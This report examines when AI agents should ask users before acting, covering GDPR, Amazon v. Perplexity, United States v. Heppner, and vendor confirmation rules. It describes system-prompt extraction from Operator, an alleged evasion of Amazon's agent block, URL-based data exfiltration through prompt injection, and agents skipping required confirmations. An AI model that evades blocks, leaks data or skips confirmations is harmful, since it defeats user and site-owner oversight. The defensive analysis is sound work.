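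The GDPR wouldn't normally protect someone in Denver who uses an American service, so in this example Dana lives in Dublin. The regulation exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, which probably includes Dana. The exemption doesn't extend to companies that supply the means of handling that data, so the company running her agent would still have duties under the GDPR.

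The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. In *PrivacyPeek*, an agent fetched a patient's whole record to report two laboratory results. That access might not meet the standard, even though the agent's answer disclosed nothing extra.

A company also needs a legal basis at the time it processes the data. For health data, it must meet a further condition under Article 9, such as having the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on consent, it must get that consent before the agent reads the letter, so an approval button at the end comes too late. Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent later doesn't make the earlier processing unlawful.

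Article 5(1)(e) limits how long a company may keep data in a form that identifies someone. Once Dana has refused approval and dropped the trip, it is harder for the company to justify keeping the letter in a log or an agent's memory. She could also ask the company to erase it under Article 17, though that right has exceptions.

Dana's mailbox also contains other people's data. If the agent opens a colleague's message about a divorce while looking for the appointment letter, the colleague hasn't agreed to that, and Dana's approving or rejecting the itinerary can't replace the colleague's agreement.

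Human approval matters more under Article 22, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects. If an agent ranks job applicants and a recruiter properly considers each case before rejecting anyone, the decision may fall outside that article. But the agent already processed the applicants' CVs when it read them, and the data minimisation rule applied from then on.

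### What regulators have said about agents

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agentic AI in January 2026, which it presented as early thinking rather than formal guidance. The ICO said that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use agents. The risks it listed include three that can arise before anyone sees a draft: purposes defined too broadly, agents processing more personal information than a task requires, and unintended use of sensitive information such as health data.

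In April 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published a report on privacy risks in large language models. The Board commissioned it from an outside expert, Isabel Barberá, so it isn't the Board's formal position. The report covers agents, and one of its worked examples is an assistant that manages travel and schedules, much like Dana's.

Both documents support the view that reading needs its own justification, but they don't settle how many messages an agent may open to find one letter. Neither is a ruling against a particular agent.

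### How Amazon v. Perplexity began

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Its optional Assistant can shop on Amazon in the customer's account. The browser runs on the customer's computer, and the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Perplexity said customers' login details stay on their devices.

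Amazon objected to the Assistant's presence in its store, regardless of what it bought. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had disguised Comet as Google Chrome. It also alleged that, within 24 hours of Amazon blocking the agent in August, Perplexity released a version that evaded the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself.

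Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win its CFAA claim, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year, whether or not a purchase followed.

On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought Amazon was likely to win whether or not its customers had let Comet into their accounts. The court wrote that Comet entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". It cited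 as loss the time Amazon's employees had spent on tools to detect and block Comet, rather than any mistaken order.

The district court relied on the earlier case Facebook v. Power Ventures, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Power Ventures had caused messages to go out through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Perplexity objected that applying the same rule to agents would let any platform shut them out regardless of what the platform's users wanted.

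The March order also required Perplexity to destroy data it had already collected, according to EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On*. Destroying it would have been a kind of compensating action for access that had already happened. The appeals court put the order on hold before it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

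### The appeals court's answer

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for a three-judge panel that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without Apple entering Amazon's computers. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant navigates by itself on instructions from Perplexity's servers. The judges accepted that no earlier case matched perfectly. They considered it significant that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, and held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves count as entering Amazon's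 computers.

The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts interpret ambiguous wording against liability. Judge Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

| | Who accesses Amazon's computers? | Is the customer's permission enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Perplexity, because its servers direct the Assistant | No |
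| Perplexity | The customer | Amazon shouldn't be able to override the customer's choice |
| District court, March 2026 | Perplexity, through Comet | No |
| Appeals court, August 2026 | The customer | Not decided |

The appeals court did not decide whether a customer can authorise an agent over a shop's objection, because it had already found that Perplexity was unlikely to have accessed Amazon's computers.

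Neither court relied on the customer's final click in its reasoning. If the district court was right, an agent that filled a cart and waited for approval would have been as unauthorised as one that paid. On the appeals court's reasoning, the customer is accessing Amazon from the first page the Assistant opens, even if she buys nothing. Both points are inferences from what each court treated as the relevant act, since neither discussed an abandoned cart.

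The ruling may not cover agents that work differently, such as those whose browser runs on the company's own servers, which contact the shop directly. The judges limited their decision to the facts before them and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including for torts (civil wrongs such as trespass). If Dana's agent used a browser on her laptop, the reasoning would help its developer against a hacking claim by the coach company, but it wouldn't address whether the agent should have typed her name into the form.

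### From hacking law to contract

The appeals court noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the judges left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's assistant. Both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). People who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke conditions they had accepted.

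That notice also concerns access. If a court upheld the conditions as Amazon reads them, a customer who used an agent only to compare prices could break them without ordering anything. The complaint only began the case, and the appeals court's decision concerned only the temporary injunction, so a final judgment was still far off. If Amazon shows that the facts differ from those the appeals court relied on, the question of who accessed its computers could come up again.

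### United States v. Heppner

Attorney-client privilege lets people keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of evidence. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, claimed it for reports he had used Anthropic's Claude to write about the defence he might offer. He prepared them after a grand jury subpoena in 2025 and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 such documents when they searched his home.

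On 10 February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could read Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Judge Rakoff (2026) explained the decision a week later in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*. He considered the fact that Claude isn't a lawyer enough to defeat the claim of privilege. He also found that the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to collect what users typed and what Claude wrote, train on both, and disclose data to third parties, including regulators.

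The judge found it harder to decide whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but conceded that they hadn't told him to do so. The judge wrote that if they had, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, as an outside specialist sometimes does.

Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. That argument failed because his lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them, and the documents didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy when he wrote them.

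The judge found that the exchanges weren't privileged when they took place and that giving them to a lawyer afterwards couldn't make them so. By the same logic, discarding a draft wouldn't make an earlier exchange privileged, though the judge didn't consider that situation. He also didn't hold that everything people tell an AI service is open to the government. The prosecutors already had the documents under a search warrant, so the case wasn't about getting chats from Anthropic.

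The ruling also leaves many ordinary uses undecided, including a lawyer's own use of AI, a client's use at a lawyer's direction, use of a non-public tool, and use of a provider with a different privacy policy (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A district court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and Judge Rakoff knew of no earlier case on the question.

### A contrary ruling and a dispute over Heppner

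In Warner v. Gilbarco, a civil case, a federal court in Michigan reached a different result the same month. The plaintiff represented herself and had used ChatGPT to work on her case. The court treated the material from that work as protected work product. It held that sharing the material with ChatGPT didn't forfeit the protection, because this was not like disclosing it to her opponent.

Two differences help reconcile the results. Warner had no lawyer and was preparing her own case, whereas Heppner had lawyers who hadn't asked for the reports. The two protections also have different rules on disclosure. Telling almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection usually survives unless the material reaches an opponent or is likely to. The same upload could therefore end attorney-client privilege but leave work-product protection intact.

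The judges seem to disagree about what an AI service is. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Judge Rakoff's approach, which likens using Claude to talking to a third party. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call his ruling flawed and warn that it threatens the legal help people can get from AI tools. They ask whether a defendant who relies on an AI translator would also lose the privilege.

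The confidentiality argument is hard to limit to chatbots. Many email providers also reserve a right to disclose data in some circumstances, yet clients routinely email their lawyers without losing privilege. Judge Rakoff responded to a similar comparison with online word processors by saying that using one doesn't make a document privileged in the first place. That response works well for Heppner's own reports, but less well for a confidential letter from a lawyer that a client later opens in such software.

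Suppose a client asks an agent with access to their mailbox to draft a reply to their lawyer. The agent retrieves the lawyer's last letter and sends it to the model provider with the request, and the client then rejects the reply. Judge Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged, he had given up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. If another court applied that reasoning to the agent, the client could lose the privilege in the letter before seeing a draft.

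But Heppner chose what to type, whereas this client might not have known that the agent would open the letter. Courts often ask whether a disclosure was voluntary, and the ruling doesn't address whether connecting a mailbox is enough to make it so. To avoid the risk, a client could keep the lawyer's messages in a folder the agent can't read.

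## Published rules on when an agent must ask

Users can set limits themselves, for example by keeping a lawyer's letters out of an agent's reach, but most rely on the product to stop and ask them at the right moment. Several companies publish rules for when their agents should ask, which show where the designers think risk begins. If a rule covers only paying and sending, its designer has decided that the agent can do everything before those steps without asking.

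### Two sets of rules from OpenAI

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that controlled a web browser by clicking and typing. Johann Rehberger obtained its hidden instructions, and Willison (2025) published parts of them in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. OpenAI had instructed Operator to ask for confirmation "before the final step of any task with external side effects", such as a purchase, an appointment or a message. The next instruction was "Do not confirm before adding items to a cart, or other intermediate steps." On Dana's trip, Operator would have asked before paying, submitting and sending, but not before the searches, the seat hold or the typing.

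In an example from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a user asks Operator to email a request for a password reset. Operator writes the message in Gmail and then asks whether to send it. The user can still stop the email, but Gmail may already have saved the text.

OpenAI's current advice to developers of such agents is that typing sensitive data into a form already counts as transmitting it, as does visiting a web address that contains it. Sensitive data includes contact details, medical information and precise location. The agent must ask first unless the user's request already gave narrow, specific consent. When it asks, the agent should say which data it will share, who will receive it and why.

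Under this rule, Dana's agent would have to ask before typing her name and phone number into the coach company's form, because "arrange the trip" doesn't mention either. The rule might also cover the clinic search, because when an agent searches in a browser, the address of the results page usually contains the query. A developer who counted "oncology clinic Minneapolis" as medical information about Dana would have to make the agent ask. But OpenAI recommends a separate web search tool for finding public information, and the list of actions that need consent doesn't mention that tool.

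The same advice includes "Do not ask early", with an exception for typing sensitive data. Under it, the agent should complete as much of the task as possible before asking, and it can combine several risky actions in one question if they are imminent and well defined. These rules are consistent as long as the developer classifies the data correctly. The agent can run a fare search that doesn't include a name, but it must ask before filling in the coach form.

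OpenAI's *Computer use* contained these rules in June 2026, and they were still in force on 5 December, on a separate page. The newer version emphasizes enforcement more. It tells developers to build the checks into the software that carries out the actions, because instructions to the model can't replace them and a single script may perform many actions. After a refusal, that software must also make clear which actions ran and which did not.

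OpenAI also offers developers a practice exercise in which an agent fills in a fictional reservation and then asks for approval to submit it. Filling in the form before asking is harmless when the details are invented, but a developer who kept that order with a real customer's name and phone number would break the rule on typing.

### Reads, writes and carts

Glean makes AI software that searches a company's data and acts on it. According to Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions*, its agents pause for confirmation before any action that creates or updates data in another system, but not before searches and lookups. Drafting an email counts as creating data, so Dana could have refused before the leave request reached her mailbox.

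Because Glean asks earlier, Dana might have to approve an email she hasn't read. Glean shows the user an editable preview for some actions, but not for creating emails or documents in Google's and Microsoft's apps. In those apps, the agent creates the draft when the user clicks "Allow", and the user edits it afterwards. Glean suggests that the agent's builder add a step that shows the text in the chat first.

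The confirmations don't apply in Slack or Microsoft Teams, and an agent's builder can turn them off for any step. A few kinds of write also run without confirmation when an agent works in the background on a schedule.

The French company Mistral makes a similar division. Its *Safety and approvals* states that Mistral's agent, Work, asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Mistral describes tools that only retrieve information as "usually safe to pre-authorize", and suggests doing so to avoid a pause at every lookup. It also warns that a user may press the stop button too late, and should "consider it as done" if an action has already reached the outside system.

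That warning applies equally to a search query. Mistral shows every tool call in the chat, including what the agent sent and what came back. Dana could open the web search and see whether it mentioned oncology, but only after the search company had received the query.

Notion, whose assistant once saved edits before users had approved them, lets workspace administrators turn off web search completely or require permission before agents visit websites. Its agents also need the user's approval to open suspicious links, but that rule wouldn't cover an ordinary page such as an oncology clinic's home page.

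Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for online sellers, includes a table of permissions that shoppers could give their agents, with a risk level for each. Completing a purchase is "High", reading saved addresses is "Medium", and creating or changing a cart is "Low".

An agent with only the "Low" permission could give a shop the user's home address, because the tool for adding an item to a cart in Mastercard's sample code can also take the recipient's name and full address. The tool returns the tax and delivery charge, but a postcode would often be enough to work out the charge. The low rating makes sense if the only risk is an unwanted purchase, since nobody pays for an abandoned cart. The ratings are suggestions and the code is only a sketch, so a real shop may work differently.

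Many developers connect agents to tools through shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol. According to the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a tool's developer can attach hints about what the tool does. If a hint marks the tool as read-only, the software running the agent may skip the confirmation step. Another hint marks a tool as "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside parties, and mainly prompts the software to treat the tool's output as potentially untrustworthy.

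A web search tool is both read-only and open-world, and neither hint leads the software to ask the user before it sends a query. By default, software should assume that a tool without hints can change or destroy data. Labelling a search tool accurately can therefore remove a question that the user would otherwise have seen.

The Model Context Protocol blog also suggests blocking open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. This rule would have blocked Dana's search, because the agent had already opened her mailbox. But the hints can't enforce anything, a dishonest developer can give false ones, and programs vary in how strictly they follow them. The nearest equivalent in wide use is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on, but it limits what an agent can change rather than what it reveals.

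| Source of the rule | Action | Is the person asked? | What has already happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions, from Willison | Adding an item to a cart | No. The question comes before the purchase | The shop has the cart and anything the agent typed |
| OpenAI, December 2026 | Typing a phone number into a form | Yes, unless the user already approved that use | The agent has read the number and opened the page |
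| Glean | Saving an email draft | Yes, in the web app | The agent has searched for what it needs |
| Mistral | Searching a connected mailbox | No, if the user has pre-authorised it | The agent has the messages before the user sees a draft |
| Notion | Opening a website | Only if an administrator requires it or the link is suspicious | The agent may have read the workspace |
| Mastercard | Changing a cart | The guide doesn't call for it | The shop may have a name and address |
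| Model Context Protocol | Searching the web with a read-only tool | The software may skip the question | The search company has the query |

### Limits on data and destinations

Some controls apply before the agent sends anything and don't require it to ask each time. OpenAI advises developers to give an agent only the access its task needs and to list the sites it may use and the actions it may take. If Dana's agent could open only messages from the clinic's scheduling office, it couldn't reveal her biopsy results, but it would also miss a change of date sent from her doctor's address.

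A list of permitted sites is simple to enforce. But according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check on the first address can miss the real destination. A short list also produces many false alarms, and people who see constant warnings learn to click through them.

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address rather than the site's reputation:

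1. A program collects the addresses of public web pages, without access to anyone's conversations.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the collection.
3. If the address is there, the page opens.
4. If it isn't, the software tells the agent to try another source or warns the user, who can decide whether to open it.

An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it. If an attacker persuaded Dana's agent to add her diagnosis to an address, that address would almost certainly be new, so the software wouldn't open it automatically. By March 2026, OpenAI also applied the check to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks. The user may see the information that would be sent, which helps more than a general warning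 about an unfamiliar link.

The check works less well for ordinary disclosures. An oncology clinic's page for visiting patients has a public address, so the agent could open it without asking, and the visit could suggest that the user is a patient. A fare page for a particular route and date reveals much less, but it might trigger a warning because its address is new. Because the check examines addresses, it wouldn't stop a coach company's script from reading what the agent typed into a form.

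Rehberger reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he considers the check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. He warns that OpenAI's own developers may not apply it everywhere. An earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

### Chrome's limits on sites

Google limits which sites its Gemini agent can use in the Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of sites for each task. The agent can only read sites in one set, but can also click and type on sites in the other. Before the agent opens a new site, a separate model checks whether the site is relevant to the task. That model sees a description of the proposed action but no raw web content, so a malicious page can't influence it directly.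 As in OpenAI's check, a program allows an address written by the model only if it is a known public one.

The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could click and type. Parker explained that Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks and to reduce unnecessary friction. In August 2026 Google Cloud still described Chrome's agent as limited to sites relevant to the task, but did not say whether the read-only set was in use.

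These limits would stop an agent from sending Dana's details to an unrelated site. They would do little to keep the coach company from learning more than she wants, because its site is relevant to her trip and the agent needs to type on its pages.

According to Parker, Chrome's agent also asks before it opens any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as those for banking or personal medical information, even just to read it. The agent might ask Dana before opening the clinic's patient portal. She could then refuse before the portal recorded a visit, though a search company might already know that she was looking for the clinic. For shopping, the agent asks late. In Google's illustration, it finds T-shirts, adds them to a cart and stops at the payment page.

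### How a draft code change can run programs

A proposed code edit can have effects before anyone has read it, because many projects automatically run programs on every proposal. This can happen even though the project's main code stays the same until somebody accepts the edit, which makes a proposed edit seem safer than a half-filled form.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent submits its work as a draft pull request, which is a proposed change that others can review. The project may also contain workflows, which are files listing commands for GitHub to run when certain events occur. Typical commands install other software, build the program and test it. If nothing holds the workflows back, this happens:

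1. The agent saves its edits to a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and opens the draft.
2. The new code triggers a workflow.
3. A machine fetches the agent's version and runs the listed commands on it, including any tests that the agent has written or changed.
4. Those programs may contact outside services. Depending on the project's settings, they may also have access to passwords and tokens.
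5. A reviewer opens the draft, reads the code and accepts or rejects it.

Rejecting the draft at the last step keeps the code out of the project, but the programs have already run. Suppose an agent fixes a shop's order emails and adds a test that sends one. If the workflow has the password for the shop's real email account, a customer could receive a confirmation for an order that doesn't exist. The reviewer might reject the change without learning that the email was sent. A prompt injection could lead the agent to do worse, such as sending the password to an outside server.

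According to GitHub, workflows don't run on the agent's code by default until someone with permission to change the project clicks "Approve and run workflows". Merging the code is a second commit point where a person must decide, because the agent can't make that decision for itself. GitHub advises checking the proposed changes before approving a run, especially any changes to the workflow files, because those files determine which commands will run.

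GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that waiting for approval delays test results. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to skip the approval and run workflows immediately. The reviewer then gets a draft with test results attached, which is much easier to judge, but can no longer stop a harmful command before it runs. A project could partly avoid this tradeoff by running ordinary tests on a machine with no passwords or network access, and asking for approval only when a workflow needs one of these.

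### What confirmations have achieved in tests

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI tested the agent without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. The *Operator System Card* reports 13 mistakes, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or more serious: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and an incorrect food order. Confirmations and related safeguards reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

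On a separate set of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation an average of 92% of the times it should have. This figure doesn't account for unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

These results support late confirmation for the errors it is meant to catch. All five serious mistakes were finished actions that a user could have stopped by answering no to a question, and none was a disclosure during preparation. The figures are nearly two years old, and today's agents are much more capable. Glean, Mistral and Notion give no measurements of their own in these rules, and Parker describes Google's automated attack tests without giving their results.

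### Asking early or late

The best argument for asking late is that the person then has a concrete proposal to judge, which is also what makes staging appealing. If the agent asks "May I contact travel companies?" before doing any work, Dana can't tell which companies it means or whether the trip will be worth the price. OpenAI recommended letting the agent do as much safe work as it could, and pausing "exactly when the next action would create external risk".

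An agent that asks later also asks less often. If it asked only at the end, it would interrupt Dana once. Under OpenAI's current rules, it might ask once before giving her details to the airline and the coach company, and again before paying and sending. If it had to ask before every step that reached an outside company, it would ask six times, once each for the clinic search, the fare query, the seat hold, the coach form and the email draft, and once at the end. Each extra fare comparison could add another question. That many questions would encourage the rubber-stamp approvals that AWS warns about.

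Early refusals can also make the draft less useful. If Dana refuses the fare query, the agent can propose a date but not a price. If she approves that plan, she will have to check it again once the price is known.

An agent can still ask a concrete question early. "Shall I give the coach company your name and phone number to reserve a place?" specifies the data, the recipient and the purpose, as OpenAI's rules require, and Dana can answer it without seeing a finished itinerary. She can't usefully answer a request for broad permission, or a long series of questions about searches that reveal almost nothing.

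The case for asking late is therefore strongest for steps that don't identify the user or reveal anything private, such as an anonymous fare query. It is weakest for steps like the coach form, where asking late would improve the draft only slightly and the company may have her details by the time she sees the draft. The clinic search is harder to place because it reveals her illness but not her identity, and the agent may be unable to plan the trip without it unless a reworded query works.

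### Whether products follow their rules

A published rule shows what a company intended when it wrote the rule, but the agent may behave differently, especially if only an instruction to the model enforces it. Operator sometimes failed to ask despite clear instructions on when to do so. Willison was amused that OpenAI relied on an instruction to keep Operator from solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

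A visible approval button may not block anything. In July 2026 GitHub introduced approvals for changes that agents suggest to a project's list of bugs and tasks, but described them as "a workflow convenience, not a security control" (GitHub, 2026). An agent with permission to edit the list can skip the suggestion and make the change directly, so the approvals are useful with a well-behaved agent but don't protect against one that is following a planted instruction.

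Rules for developers affect users less directly. A company that builds a travel agent on OpenAI's models can copy the advice on typing, adapt it or overlook it, and Dana could not easily tell which it had done.

Researchers could settle some of this from outside by giving an agent invented personal details and a task like Dana's, recording every request that left the browser, and noting when each question appeared. If the agent sent the phone number to the coach company before asking, the product would have broken the rule. The study of web forms that send text before submission used much the same method, with an automated browser in place of an agent. The agent test would miss anything the agent's company shared from its own servers, because outside researchers can't record that traffic.
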